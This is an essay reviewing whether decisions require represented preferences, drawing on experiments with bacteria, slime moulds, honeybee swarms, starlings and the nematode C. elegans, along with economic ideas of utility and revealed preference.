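# Whether Decisions Need Represented Preferences: What Animal Choice Shows

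## What it means to represent a preference

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers rely heavily on the idea because people ordinarily explain a choice by saying that the agent preferred one option and acted on that preference. This explanation suggests that the agent stores a ranking, or a set of values from which a ranking follows, and uses it when choosing. Whether an agent needs such a representation to decide is disputed. Animals and simpler organisms can help answer the question because those that make choices range from single cells with no nervous system to monkeys with billions of neurons.

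Whether decisions need represented preferences depends on what "preference", "represented" and "decision" mean, and some definitions settle the question without any evidence from animals. If a preference is just a regularity in what an animal picks, and a decision is just the picking, then an agent needs no inner ranking, because almost anything can produce a regularity. But if deciding means, by definition, consulting one's own stated aims, then an agent does need an inner ranking or something like one, and most animals never decide at all.

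### What counts as a decision

On the broadest definition, a decision is the selection of one option from a set on the basis of characteristics that the chooser can perceive. Even this definition excludes an animal that turns left at every fork, whatever lies there. Reid (2023) favours it in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, because it relies on observable actions and assumes nothing about the underlying mechanism.

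Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist of learning, holds that a decision needs some process beyond the ones that produce each action when there is no competition. His view appears in a chapter of *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making* that he wrote with Seed, Clayton and other colleagues. Consider a starling that pecks a blue key, presented alone, after a delay that varies. It does the same with a red key, but the delays tend to be longer if red brings a poorer reward. When both keys are lit, the two processes could run as a race, each just as it would alone, with the first to finish producing the peck and blocking the other. Nothing in the bird would compare blue with red. If starlings work this way, Dickinson argues, they choose without deciding. Alex Kacelnik, a behavioural ecologist who also co-wrote the chapter, describes the same race as a decision-making mechanism that involves no evaluation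 at the time of choice.

Seed and colleagues call this disagreement partly terminological, and they are surely right about the word "decision". But whatever we call it, experiments can test whether a starling facing two keys goes through any step that it doesn't go through when facing one. Even a bird that met Dickinson's standard might have no stored ranking, since two processes that merely suppressed each other when both were running would supply that extra step.

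The computer scientist Bergstra gives the narrowest of these definitions in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012). He requires a decision taker to have explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve them, and he requires the decision to produce a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract. He concludes that animals cannot take decisions and only "determine" their actions, though he grants that his definition is exotic. This definition settles the present question before any animal's behavior has been observed. The broad definition is a better starting point because it leaves the mechanism to be discovered. It treats Dickinson's extra process as a feature that some choosers may have and others lack.

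### Three readings of "it prefers A to B"

Someone who reports that a rat prefers sugar water to plain water may mean that the rat, with both bottles in reach, drank from the sugared one on 80 out of 100 trials. A preference in this sense is a pattern in the rat's recorded choices.

The same words may mean that the rat would drink the sugar water if it now had both bottles in front of it. This is a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in certain conditions, whatever produces it. A rat can have the disposition before anyone has run a trial. Or the speaker may mean that some state inside the rat ranks sugar water above plain water and helps cause the drinking. This last claim is the strongest. It would explain the disposition, and it can be false of a rat even when the other two are true.

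Economists have long argued over these readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. The entry treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which is closer to the inner state than to the pattern. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012) names the two camps. Behaviourists take preferences to be constructs that re-describe what people do, while mentalists, including Dietrich and List, take them to be real phenomena, as electrons are for physicists. Philosophers still dispute which reading deserves the word "preference", but one can ask which of the three holds for a given animal without settling that.

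Seed and colleagues describe two experiments that show how much the readings can differ. Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to peck a blue key when hungry, for food that came after 15 seconds, and a red key when partly fed, for food that came after 10. Offered both keys later, the birds chose blue, the slower one. The timing of their pecks was accurate for both keys, so they had not misremembered the delays. The researchers propose that blue had acquired a higher value during training, when the birds' need was greater. In a very similar experiment, locusts learned that each of two odours signalled a blade of grass of the same size, one odour when they were hungry and the other when they were sated. They later preferred the odour from the hungry sessions. But earlier neurobiological work suggests that the cause lies in their odour receptors, and the locusts seem to smell that odour more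 intensely. Both species show the same kind of pattern and the same kind of disposition, but if both explanations are right, only the starlings have anything like a value attached to an option.

### Two devices that choose alike

Two imaginary devices choose between foods, always two at a time. The first stores a table that lists which food to take from every possible pair, and it looks up each pair it is offered. The second stores one number for each food, say 10 for raisins and 4 for oats, and takes the food with the larger number. If the table agrees with the numbers, the two devices will make the same choice from every pair, and an observer who sees only the choices can't work out which device made them, however long the record.

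Both devices represent something. An explicit representation is an inner state that stands for something, that one can pick out from the rest of the system, and that the processes behind behaviour use. A table entry meets all three conditions. Spitzer's (2016) *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on a distinction of Daniel Dennett's, counts the entries of a lookup table as explicit for this reason. Device one doesn't represent what a food is worth. Device two does, but it has no entry for the fact that raisins beat oats. That fact is implicit in device two, which in Dennett's usage means that it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. People who ask whether an animal represents its preferences usually have something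 like device two in mind, although the phrase, taken literally, fits device one better.

Dennett's scheme has a further category, the tacit, and his example is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without storing that sum or any rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to produce the right answers. Both devices are partly like the calculator. Device two takes the larger number, but it need not store an instruction to do so.

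Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, thought the difference between representing a rule and merely executing it mattered a great deal. He started from a programmer's remark, which Dennett had heard, that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for beating the program, yet nothing in the program amounted to that goal. Cummins described several ways this could happen. In one, the program's only goal is early control of the centre, but good opponents frustrate the attempt and the queen has to come out to protect the knights. The regularity then depends as much on the opponents' play as on the program. In another, the program does contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. Even then, Cummins argued, it executes the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, and so has only a behavioural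 disposition. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and uses that record later.

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations, since a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it. The word can be used this way, but natural selection has given every evolved choice mechanism a function of this kind. Every animal that chooses would then represent how to choose, and the original question would again be trivial. The question is substantive only if it is about explicit representation.

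The devices differ in how much they store and, more importantly, in how they respond to change. With n foods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so device one needs 45 table entries for ten foods and 4,950 for a hundred, while device two needs only 10 numbers and 100 numbers. Suppose the ten foods have the values 1 to 10, with raisins at the top, and the raisins go bad. In device two, the raisin number drops to 0, and raisins then lose to all nine other foods. A smaller drop to 6.5 would make raisins lose only to the three foods worth 7, 8 and 9. In device one, nine separate entries must be corrected. If only the entry for raisins and oats has been corrected, the device chooses oats over raisins but still chooses raisins over everything else. Adding an eleventh food requires one new number in device two and ten new entries in device one. With ten foods, losing a number disrupts nine choices, while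 losing a table entry disrupts one.

Evidence of representation comes from which choices change together, never from a single choice. To find out which device an animal resembles, an experimenter has to change the value of one thing in one setting and see what happens in others. Learning researchers do this when they lower the value of a reward away from the action that earns it. The inference can fail, because a table with a routine that corrected all nine raisin entries at once would pass for device two. But that routine would need a single signal that raisins had gone bad, which is already close to having a number for raisins. If two mechanisms behaved alike under every change an experimenter could think of, experimenters could hope to tell them apart only by examining the nervous system, as Seed and colleagues point out.

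### Utility, consistency and policy

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that an agent prefers A to B if and only if u(A) > u(B). In this plain version only the order of the numbers matters, so 10, 4 and 1 represent the same preferences as 1,000, 5 and 2. Device two contains a utility function. Device one doesn't, but an observer could write one down that fits all its choices. This makes device one an as-if maximiser, a system that chooses as though it were maximising some utility function, whether or not it contains one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that theorists construct utility in this sense to reflect a preference ordering, and that it differs from the older idea of utility as a quantity of pleasure.

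Preferences over a finite set of options fit such a function exactly when they are complete and transitive. Complete means that any two options are either ranked or tied. Transitive means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Device two therefore cannot choose in a circle, but device one can if its table happens to contain one. The table for ten foods can be filled in 2⁴⁵ ways, about 35 trillion, and only 3,628,800 of them, roughly one in ten million, are free of circles. Consistent choice over many options is therefore some evidence of an orderly mechanism, which is one reason to test for it even in a worm. It does not show that the mechanism stores values, because training or natural selection could have filled in a table consistently.

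Not every failure of transitivity is evidence against stored values. The encyclopedia's example is a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but the first and last clearly taste different. An animal that stored a value for every option but had a coarse sense of taste would show the same pattern.

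Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that adding a third option does not change the relative preference between the first two. Device two would satisfy it on a larger menu if its number for each option stayed the same whatever else was on offer. Slime moulds sometimes violate it. In an experiment by Latty and Beekman that Reid reviews, they showed no preference between two options, one with more concentrated food and the other with less exposure to light, but their preference shifted when a third, inferior option was present. This result is evidence against one fixed number per option, but the organism might still calculate new numbers for each menu.

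A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It can describe a rat that drinks from the sugared bottle four times in five, or a device that always does the same thing in the same situation. The two food-choosing devices have the same policy until the raisins go bad, so even a complete description of what an animal does in every present situation would not show how it works inside.

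### Loose and strict senses of "goal-directed"

In the loose sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it reliably reaches some end state from varied starting points, as when a thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from above or below. "Goal-seeking" is a better name for this.

Learning researchers define a goal-directed action more strictly, as one that depends on knowledge of its outcome and on the outcome's current value. Seed and colleagues set out Dickinson's two criteria for it. The goal criterion requires the behaviour to respond at once to a change in the goal's value, even if the change took place elsewhere and the animal has never experienced the action leading to the altered goal. The instrumental criterion requires sensitivity to the causal link between action and outcome, so that a rat pressing a lever for pellets can change its behaviour or stop once pressing no longer brings them.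 Device two does not meet this standard because it stores what each food is worth but not which action brings which food. If the raisins lay behind one of two levers, it would have no basis for pressing either.

Some animals fit the scheme badly. According to the same chapter, a lost honeybee that recognises a landmark can use a map-like representation to work out the direction and distance to its hive, then fly a route it has never flown before. The bee seems to be using a representation to get something it wants. But on the chapter's account, it probably has no concept of cause, so it is unlikely to know that flying in that direction will *cause* it to get home.

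Knowing what one wants is also different from having a self-model, which is an agent's representation of itself as one thing among others, with its own states and capacities. Device two contains numbers that represent the worth of foods but has no representation of itself, so it can rank raisins above oats without representing that it is the one ranking them.

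## Choosing without a central evaluator: bacteria, slime moulds, bee swarms and starlings

Both of the imaginary food-choosing devices choose in one place, by looking up a pair in a table or by checking which of two numbers is larger. Many living things seem to have no such place. Bacteria, slime moulds, bee swarms and starlings can each end up with one option rather than another, and the leading accounts of how they do it include no step at which something weighs the options together. These accounts differ a good deal in the steps they do include.

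### A bacterium with a few seconds of memory

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several long filaments. When the motors at their bases all turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell along a fairly straight run for about a second. When a motor switches to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell can only change how often it tumbles; it cannot steer towards food.

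The bacterium tumbles less when an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, has become more concentrated over the past few seconds. Runs that happen to lead up a gradient therefore last longer than runs that lead down, so the cell moves towards the source without choosing a direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell swims back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.5 seconds going up and 1 second going down. After 50 runs each way, it has swum up for 75 seconds and down for 50, which leaves it half a millimetre nearer the source, or 250 times its own length.

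Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that the comparison is between two moments rather than between the two ends of the cell. They abruptly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative, into a solution with more attractant. The new solution was uniform, so no direction was better than any other, but the cells still stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while before returning to normal.

Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which then makes the motors turn clockwise. When attractant binds to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active within a fraction of a second, and the cell tumbles less often. More slowly, other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors, which restores the first enzyme's usual activity. Because the number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration of attractant, it serves as a record of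 the recent concentration, and the rate of tumbling depends on the difference between that record and the current concentration.

The methyl groups arguably meet all three conditions for an explicit representation. They stand for a recent concentration, a chemist can measure them separately, and the machinery that produces swimming uses them. But they don't represent a place, a direction or a source of food. They also don't record that rich surroundings are better than poor ones, because a cell adapted to a high concentration of aspartate tumbles about as often as one adapted to a low concentration.

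In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together, and the cells responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration. Different receptors act on the same pool of the protein CheY, so unlike substances trade off on a single quantity. Someone could call that quantity a value, but it sums up how conditions are changing where the cell is now, and the cell never has separate figures for different patches.

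### How a slime mould commits itself

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can cover more than 900 square centimetres. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) describes how it commits to a food source. Each part of the cell pulses in a rhythm that pumps fluid through a network of veins. The rhythm speeds up where the cell touches food and slows down where it meets something harmful, such as light, and each part draws its neighbours towards its own rhythm. More fluid then flows through the veins that lead to the food, which thickens them and lets them carry still more, while veins elsewhere shrink. Nakagaki and colleagues filled a maze with slime mould and put food at two points, and after four hours most of the moulds had connected the two by the shortest route.

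Beekman and Latty thought it still unclear how the oscillations process information, a question that later physical work has partly answered. *Emergence of behaviour in a self-organized living matter network* found that an attractive stimulus brings out regular patterns of contraction from a large and variable repertoire, and that these patterns accompany movement. For *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025), physicists confined starved moulds to dark patches surrounded by blue light. The moulds filled and explored the patch. They then broke out along its longest axis, according to ScienceAlert's *Physicists discover how slime mold makes decisions without a brain*. The shape of the trap, rather than anything attractive outside it, seems to have set the direction.

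Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, tested whether slime mould can use what it has found in the past. They used a two-armed bandit problem, in which a player has to find out which of two slot machines pays better while playing them. They placed 0.025 grams of slime mould between two strips, each with 31 one-millimetre sites. Some sites were plain agar and some contained oats, and the first site on each strip always had food so that the cell would start exploring both. A camera photographed the strips every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the researchers counted the strip whose end the cell reached first as its choice.

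When the strips were equally good, the cells explored both to the same extent. When one strip had eight evenly spaced food sites and the other had four, the cells explored about seven sites on each and then advanced rapidly along the better one, and the vast majority reached its end first. When the food was scattered at random, the first few sites often favoured the worse strip. The cells then explored more sites, about 11, and most still chose the better strip. Most also chose the better strip when it had 16 food sites and the other had 11. In the hardest version, both strips had eight food sites, but the food varied in strength and one strip had twice as much oat overall. The cells explored about 12 sites and again chose the better strip significantly more often than expected by chance.

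Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules to see which best predicted the cells' moves. The winner, which they call Relative Successes, gives the probability of moving right as

P(right) = A_R / (A_L + A_R),

where A_R and A_L are the numbers of food sites found so far on the right and left, each with one added at the start. A cell that has found five on the right and two on the left goes right with probability 6/9, or two in three. Another successful move to the right raises this to 7/10. Plain agar sites don't count at all. A rule on which the cell simply follows nearby food did poorly, which is good evidence that past finds matter.

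The formula contains two running totals, but it describes only the cell's moves, and the cell may not store the totals. Reid and colleagues point out that the cell could follow the formula through local reinforcement alone, with each part of the body exploiting its surroundings more strongly where there was food. The totals would then exist only as differences in the cell's body, perhaps in how wide its tubes are and how much fluid they carry. Nobody in this study altered the tubes on one side to see whether the odds changed, so we don't know whether anything in the cell stands for "five on the right".

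Some of the mould's memory lies outside its body. It leaves a trail of slime and avoids crossing it, and Beekman and Latty report that this gets it out of a U-shaped trap in which it otherwise gets stuck. It will cross the trail if it detects food on the far side. They also report a study by Dussutour and colleagues, who found that slime moulds grow most densely on a diet with twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When the researchers offered eleven foods at once, none of them adequate alone, the moulds spread over them in the proportions that made up the right mixture. A ranking of foods could not produce this result by itself, because it would only pick out the best food, whereas the mould's use of each food depends on what the rest of the cell is absorbing.

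### A third food changes the choice

The slime moulds whose preference shifted when a third, inferior food was present still had transitive preferences, as Latty and Beekman reported in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (2010), so they were not choosing erratically. The shift was large, according to the figures in Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. Offered 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light, the moulds went to each equally often. When the researchers added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which the moulds mostly ignored, about 80% went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food.

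Latty and Beekman concluded that the mould values each food by comparing it with the others available. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler explanation that involves no comparison. In their model, commitment to an option attracts further commitment and also decays at a steady rate. The attraction is weak at first but grows disproportionately once commitment passes a threshold.

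When options are equal in quality and commitment is measured in units of that threshold, a small lead grows in the model's basic case only if the options average more than one unit each. If the whole system has 2.5 units to distribute, two options average 1.25 each, so any small lead grows until one option has 2 units and the other has 0.5. Adding a third option lowers the average to 0.83, which is enough to make a small lead shrink until all three have equal shares.

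When options differ in quality, too little feedback leaves the system spread across them, and too much makes it stick with whichever option got ahead early, regardless of its quality. In one case with three options, only 36% of the commitment in the model goes to the best and 32% to each of the others, while under other settings 96% goes to the best. The right strength of feedback increases with the number of options, so a system tuned to choose well among four can choose badly between two. Nicolis and colleagues call this highly counterintuitive.

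This explains the 80% and 20% only if the two original foods were not quite tied. The model gives each option a single quality, so it treats two equal foods alike, and a third food can't systematically favour one of them. If the dark 3% food was slightly better all along, feedback too strong for two options would have hidden this, because each mould would have stuck with whichever food it happened to build up on first. The same feedback could be about right for three options. That would be consistent with the results, though Nicolis and colleagues did not fit their model to them.

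It is unclear how strongly the feedback pushes a slime mould towards a single option. Nicolis and colleagues say that a slime mould usually settles on just one of many identical foods, yet the cells in the bandit experiment explored identical strips equally. The mould's size may matter. In the model of *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making*, a system above a certain size concentrates on one of two identical foods, but a very large one goes back to using both.

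### When inconsistent choice pays

Violations of independence, which economists call irrational, may not be mistakes. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), by John McNamara and colleagues, shows that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and independence. This happens because the food in front of it may soon disappear, or better food may soon turn up.

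For example, a bird might have a choice between a food worth 4 for certain and flying to a tree where a food worth 6 has an even chance of being gone when the bird arrives. The tree is worth 3 on average, so the bird should take the 4. Now suppose the same tree also always has a third food, worth 3. The flight then brings 6 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 4.5, so the bird should go to the tree. Adding the least valuable of the three foods has given the bird a good reason to change its choice.

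Training can also make choices look irrational. A person can read about a third option, but a bird has to experience it many times, which may leave it hungrier or better fed than the birds it is compared with. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that an inferior option shifted starlings' choices only when the birds' energy state also differed between the conditions. This explanation suits trained birds better than slime moulds, whose choices needed no training.

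These arguments weaken the inference from inconsistent choices to the absence of stored values, because the bird in the example could be calculating the value of each flight perfectly. They also don't support the conclusion that the bird does store values. Natural selection could have produced the right behaviour through a positive feedback loop that calculates nothing, and an optimality model describes what the behaviour achieves without identifying the mechanism that produces it.

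### Bees that judge one site each

A honeybee swarm looking for a home contains thousands of bees, but only a few hundred of them, the scouts, inspect cavities. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and performs a waggle dance, which indicates the direction and distance of the site. She repeats the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow dances more or less at random, inspect the site and dance in turn if they find it good. Few scouts visit more than one site, so hardly any bee can compare sites.

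Scouts are also rather unreliable judges, and two of them may dance very different amounts for the same cavity. The swarm still does well because many bees contribute and because each scout dances about 15 fewer circuits after every trip. Suppose a scout from an excellent site starts with 90 circuits and one from a mediocre site starts with 30. The first performs 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 circuits, a total of 315, while the second performs 30 and 15, a total of 45. The better site's initial advantage of three to one therefore grows to seven to one, even without any dancing by recruits.

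The swarm's choice is settled at the nest sites, not in the swarm itself. When some 20 or 30 scouts are at one cavity at the same time, they begin to signal to the other bees that it is time to go. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave five swarms a choice of five boxes. One box held 40 litres, a size that bees like, and the other four held only 15 litres each. Four of the five swarms chose the large box.

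Seeley and others later found that rival groups of scouts suppress each other as well as race. Scouts from one site butt their heads against dancers for another and emit a short beep, which makes the dancers more likely to stop. Dickinson requires this sort of additional process for a decision, but here it operates between bees, and none of them needs to know which site is better.

Splitting the work this way can make the group more consistent than its members. Beekman and Latty report that individual ants change their preferences when a decoy is added. In some tests of the same kind, colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which also send out scouts to find a home, do not change theirs. Nicolis and colleagues attribute the colonies' stability to weak feedback, since an ant that has found a good nest leads recruits there one at a time.

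### Starlings and the race between responses

Alex Kacelnik's sequential choice model starts from the fact that a starling probing a lawn mostly meets one prey item at a time, and can either take it or keep looking. The bird therefore benefits from responding quickly to items that are good by local standards and slowly to items that are not. On Kacelnik's model, it has no further mechanism for choosing between two options. It responds to each separately, and the faster response determines the choice, which is the kind of race Dickinson declined to call a decision.

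Kacelnik and colleagues call this a horse race. They contrast it with a tug of war, in which the options pull against each other at the moment of choice. Their example of a tug of war is Charles Darwin's list of reasons for and against marrying. Beekman and Latty think the slime mould's feedback is closer to the race.

The model makes predictions from trials in which the bird sees only one option. Suppose a starling pecks A after 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 seconds on three such trials, and pecks B after 1.1, 1.6 and 1.4 seconds. Pairing every A time with every B time gives nine races:

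| | B takes 1.1 s | B takes 1.6 s | B takes 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1.0 s | A | A | A |
| A takes 1.2 s | B | A | A |
| A takes 0.9 s | A | A | A |

The bird should choose A about eight times in nine, and it should be no slower with two options than with one. The average winning time is 1.02 seconds, compared with 1.03 for A alone and 1.37 for B alone. The predicted drop in response time is larger when the bird chooses B, because B wins only with its fastest response, at 1.1 seconds. A bird that compared the options before choosing should take longer when offered two.

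Freidin, Aw and Kacelnik tested the first prediction in 2009. Their starlings learned about each option separately, including one that brought no food and only moved the bird on to the next trial. The birds' response times in this phase predicted which option they later chose from a pair and how strongly they preferred it. In *Choosing fast and simply* (2020), Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik also tested the second prediction and found that birds responded faster when they had a choice. Both results support the race, but they come from Kacelnik's group, and a comparison could be too quick to measure.

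A race is also compatible with a result that people usually take as evidence of comparison. Bateson (2002) gave starlings three options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. The birds' choices were transitive, but they favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when the third was also available. Bateson considered this consistent with birds valuing options relative to one another. But if a third option C, with times of 1.05, 1.8 and 2.0 seconds, joins the race above, it loses to A in eight of nine pairings and to B in six. In the 27 possible three-way races, A wins 22, C wins 3 and B wins 2. The ratio of A's wins to B's rises from 8 to 1 to 11 to 1, although each option still runs as it would alone. Other times for C can lower the ratio instead, so the race doesn't predict Bateson's result, but it shows that the result doesn't require a comparison.

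### Is a response time a stored value?

One could object that the starling does have values. What A and B have brought the bird in the past has shaped something in it that makes it respond to A in about 1 second and to B in about 1.4 seconds. That something could be called the value of A and the value of B.

In the starling's case this seems largely right, and Kacelnik and colleagues say so. On their account, the bird learns a value for each option, relative to what else is usually available, and its response time expresses that value. If A gets worse and the bird responds to it more slowly, A will do worse against every other option at once, as the raisins did in the device with one number per food. The race removes the step that compares these values, so the preference for A over B is only implicit in the bird, as it was in that device.

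The reply is weaker if it relies on speed alone. A bird might peck a key quickly because the key is bright or close, just as the locusts trained when hungry seem to have preferred an odour because they smelled it more strongly. Response speed is evidence of a stored value only if it changes when the outcome's worth changes and the key stays the same.

The other three systems differ in what their signals stand for. A scout's dance varies with the quality of one site, and other bees use it, so it comes as close to a stored value as anything in the starling. A thick vein in a slime mould reflects food found at its end, but it is also the means of reaching that food, and it can be thick merely because it thickened first. The methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors do not correspond to any option. If all of these counted as values, so would the depth of a river bed, which reflects past flow and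 channels future flow, and the claim that choosers need values would no longer rule anything out.

### Whether these are decisions

Severs and Wang (2025), in their review *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, warn that if biologists define decisions too liberally, nearly any adaptive response will count, including simple reflexes, while a definition modelled too strictly on humans will overlook mechanisms that work in other ways. Reid partly shares the first concern, since he thinks a slime mould could make most of its choices between two foods just by moving towards or away from a stimulus. He makes an exception for an experiment by Mori and Koaze, in which moulds picked the shorter of two routes around a ring and seemed to respond to the ratio of the lengths.

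The broad definition requires only that the chooser select among options it can perceive. By that definition, the slime mould on its two strips and the starling both decide. *E. coli* is a doubtful case because it encounters one concentration at a time and can only keep going or tumble.

Severs and Wang propose to reserve the word for processes in which a self-regulating system's past choices shape its later ones. They call the lasting effect of past outcomes a time-print, and the slime trail is their main example. In the simplest version of their model,

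T(next) = αT + βO,

where T is the time-print, O is the latest outcome, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the past fades. With α at one half, each outcome counts half as much after every step. They argue that organisms can choose by such means without explicit representations, while allowing that one could read time-prints as representations of a minimal sort.

Their equations don't fully support the first half of this. The model converts the time-print into an action by making the probability of each action depend on its utility, so it requires a utility for every action the organism could take. These utilities may be only the modeller's way of describing a mould that contains none, which would make the mould an as-if maximiser. But then the evidence that it contains none has to come from its veins, oscillations and slime, because the mathematics uses utilities from the start.

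## Consistent choice in a worm with 302 neurons

Severs and Wang start with utilities and derive an organism's choices from them. Economists have a test that works in the opposite direction, checking whether any utility function could fit a record of what someone chose at various prices. The test needs only choices, so biologists can apply it to animals. One group has applied it to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The worms passed, but the test is easier to pass than it looks.

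### Choices that no utility function fits

The test grew out of Samuelson's proposal to define preferences in terms of choice. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, economists infer that the shopper likes the first at least as much as the second. They call this a revealed preference. Preferences inferred this way can contradict each other only if there are at least two purchases to compare.

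Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on oranges at $2 each and apples at $1 each, and buys four oranges. The next week the prices have swapped, and the shopper spends another $8 on four apples. In the first week, the shopper could have bought eight apples but chose four oranges. If more fruit is always better than less, the shopper must value four oranges more than four apples. But by the same reasoning about the second week, the shopper must value four apples more than four oranges, so no utility function fits both purchases.

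Always buying the more expensive fruit is among the most inconsistent habits a shopper can have. A shopper who buys only oranges, four in the first week and eight in the second, is consistent. So is one who always buys the cheaper fruit, because the eight oranges bought in the second week would have cost $16 in the first, more than the shopper had to spend.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. If a shopper bought A when B was affordable, and B when C was affordable, then buying C when A would have cost less violates the axiom. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when there is a utility function that always ranks more above less and ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the shopper could have afforded.

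Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how badly a record violates the axiom. The index is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which the record contains no contradiction when each purchase counts as preferred only to bundles costing up to e times the amount spent. The first shopper scores 0.5, because each rejected bundle would have cost $4 out of the $8 spent. A shopper who bought three oranges and two apples in the first week, then two oranges and three apples in the second, would also violate the axiom, but would score 0.875 because each rejected bundle would have cost $7. A record without violations scores 1.

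### Selling bacteria to worms

*C. elegans* eats bacteria by contracting its throat rhythmically, and each contraction, or pump, swallows a little liquid. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) treated these pumps as the worm's money. A pump takes in roughly the same volume whatever the liquid contains, so a worm gets twice as many bacteria per pump from a suspension twice as dense. The researchers therefore defined a food's price as 1 divided by its density.

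The goods were two kinds of bacteria: *Comamonas*, on which worms grow fast, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp in a small chip held each worm by its middle at the border between streams of the two bacteria, leaving its head free to swing from one to the other. For 12 minutes, electrodes recorded every pump while a camera recorded which stream the mouth was in.

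A human shopper in such an experiment has a fixed budget, which forces a trade-off between goods. The worms had no budget, but the chip also forced a trade-off because each pump could take in food from only one stream. The researchers calculated how much of each food a worm ate by multiplying the food's share of the worm's pumps by its density. A worm that made 70% of its pumps in *Comamonas* at density 1 and 30% in *Bacillus* at density 3 would count as having eaten 0.7 units of the first and 0.9 of the second.

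The researchers trained some of the worms by keeping them for 18 to 24 hours on a plate with eight patches of each food. The untrained worms had encountered only *E. coli*, their usual laboratory diet. The researchers then offered seven combinations of food densities, each equivalent to one of the shopper's weeks. They tested 104 trained and 99 untrained worms, each on only one combination, so that being full from one test would not affect a worm's choices in another.

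When the two foods were equally dense, both groups used more than half their pumps to eat *Comamonas*, and the trained worms used a larger share than the untrained. The share rose as *Comamonas* became denser relative to *Bacillus*. When *Comamonas* was very dilute, both groups used most of their pumps to eat *Bacillus*, so a large enough difference in density could overcome the preference.

Katzen and colleagues averaged the worms at each combination and found no violation of the axiom in either group, which amounts to an Afriat index of 1. They also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

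U = (βC^ρ + (1 − β)B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C and B are the amounts of *Comamonas* and *Bacillus* eaten, and β is the weight on *Comamonas*. The exponent ρ sets how readily one food replaces the other. When ρ = 1, a fixed amount of one food always makes up for the loss of a unit of the other, while lower values favour mixtures. The function fitted the choices of both groups closely, and training raised both β and ρ.

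### An easy test to pass

Katzen and colleagues calculated that a worm choosing its share of pumps at random for each of the seven combinations would have passed the test 87% of the time. They acknowledge this weakness and respond with a set of 11 budgets that earlier researchers had used with people, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. They used the curve from their seven combinations to predict what worms would choose from these budgets, without testing any worms on them, and the predicted choices passed with a probability of at least 98%.

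The worms could hardly have failed the test. Katzen and colleagues prove that no violation can occur if the share spent on a good never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The inconsistent shopper did the reverse, spending everything on oranges when they were expensive and nothing on them when they were cheap. The experiment found that the worms' curve rises steadily, and it follows mathematically that choices read off the curve will pass on any set of budgets, apart from noise.

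The good fit of a utility function that also describes people adds little to this, because it is largely the same finding. For a consumer with this function and a ρ between 0 and 1, the share of the budget spent on *Comamonas* follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the price ratio. That curve has the same formula, with two adjustable numbers, as the one the researchers had already fitted to the worms' choices.

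Averaging makes the test even easier to pass, because the average of many erratic worms can look like one consistent consumer. If every worm had chosen its share at random, the average would have been close to one half at every price, and spending half the budget on each good at every price never violates the axiom. Price had a very strong effect on the real worms, so they were not choosing at random. But each worm faced only one budget, so the experiment can't show that any single worm is consistent.

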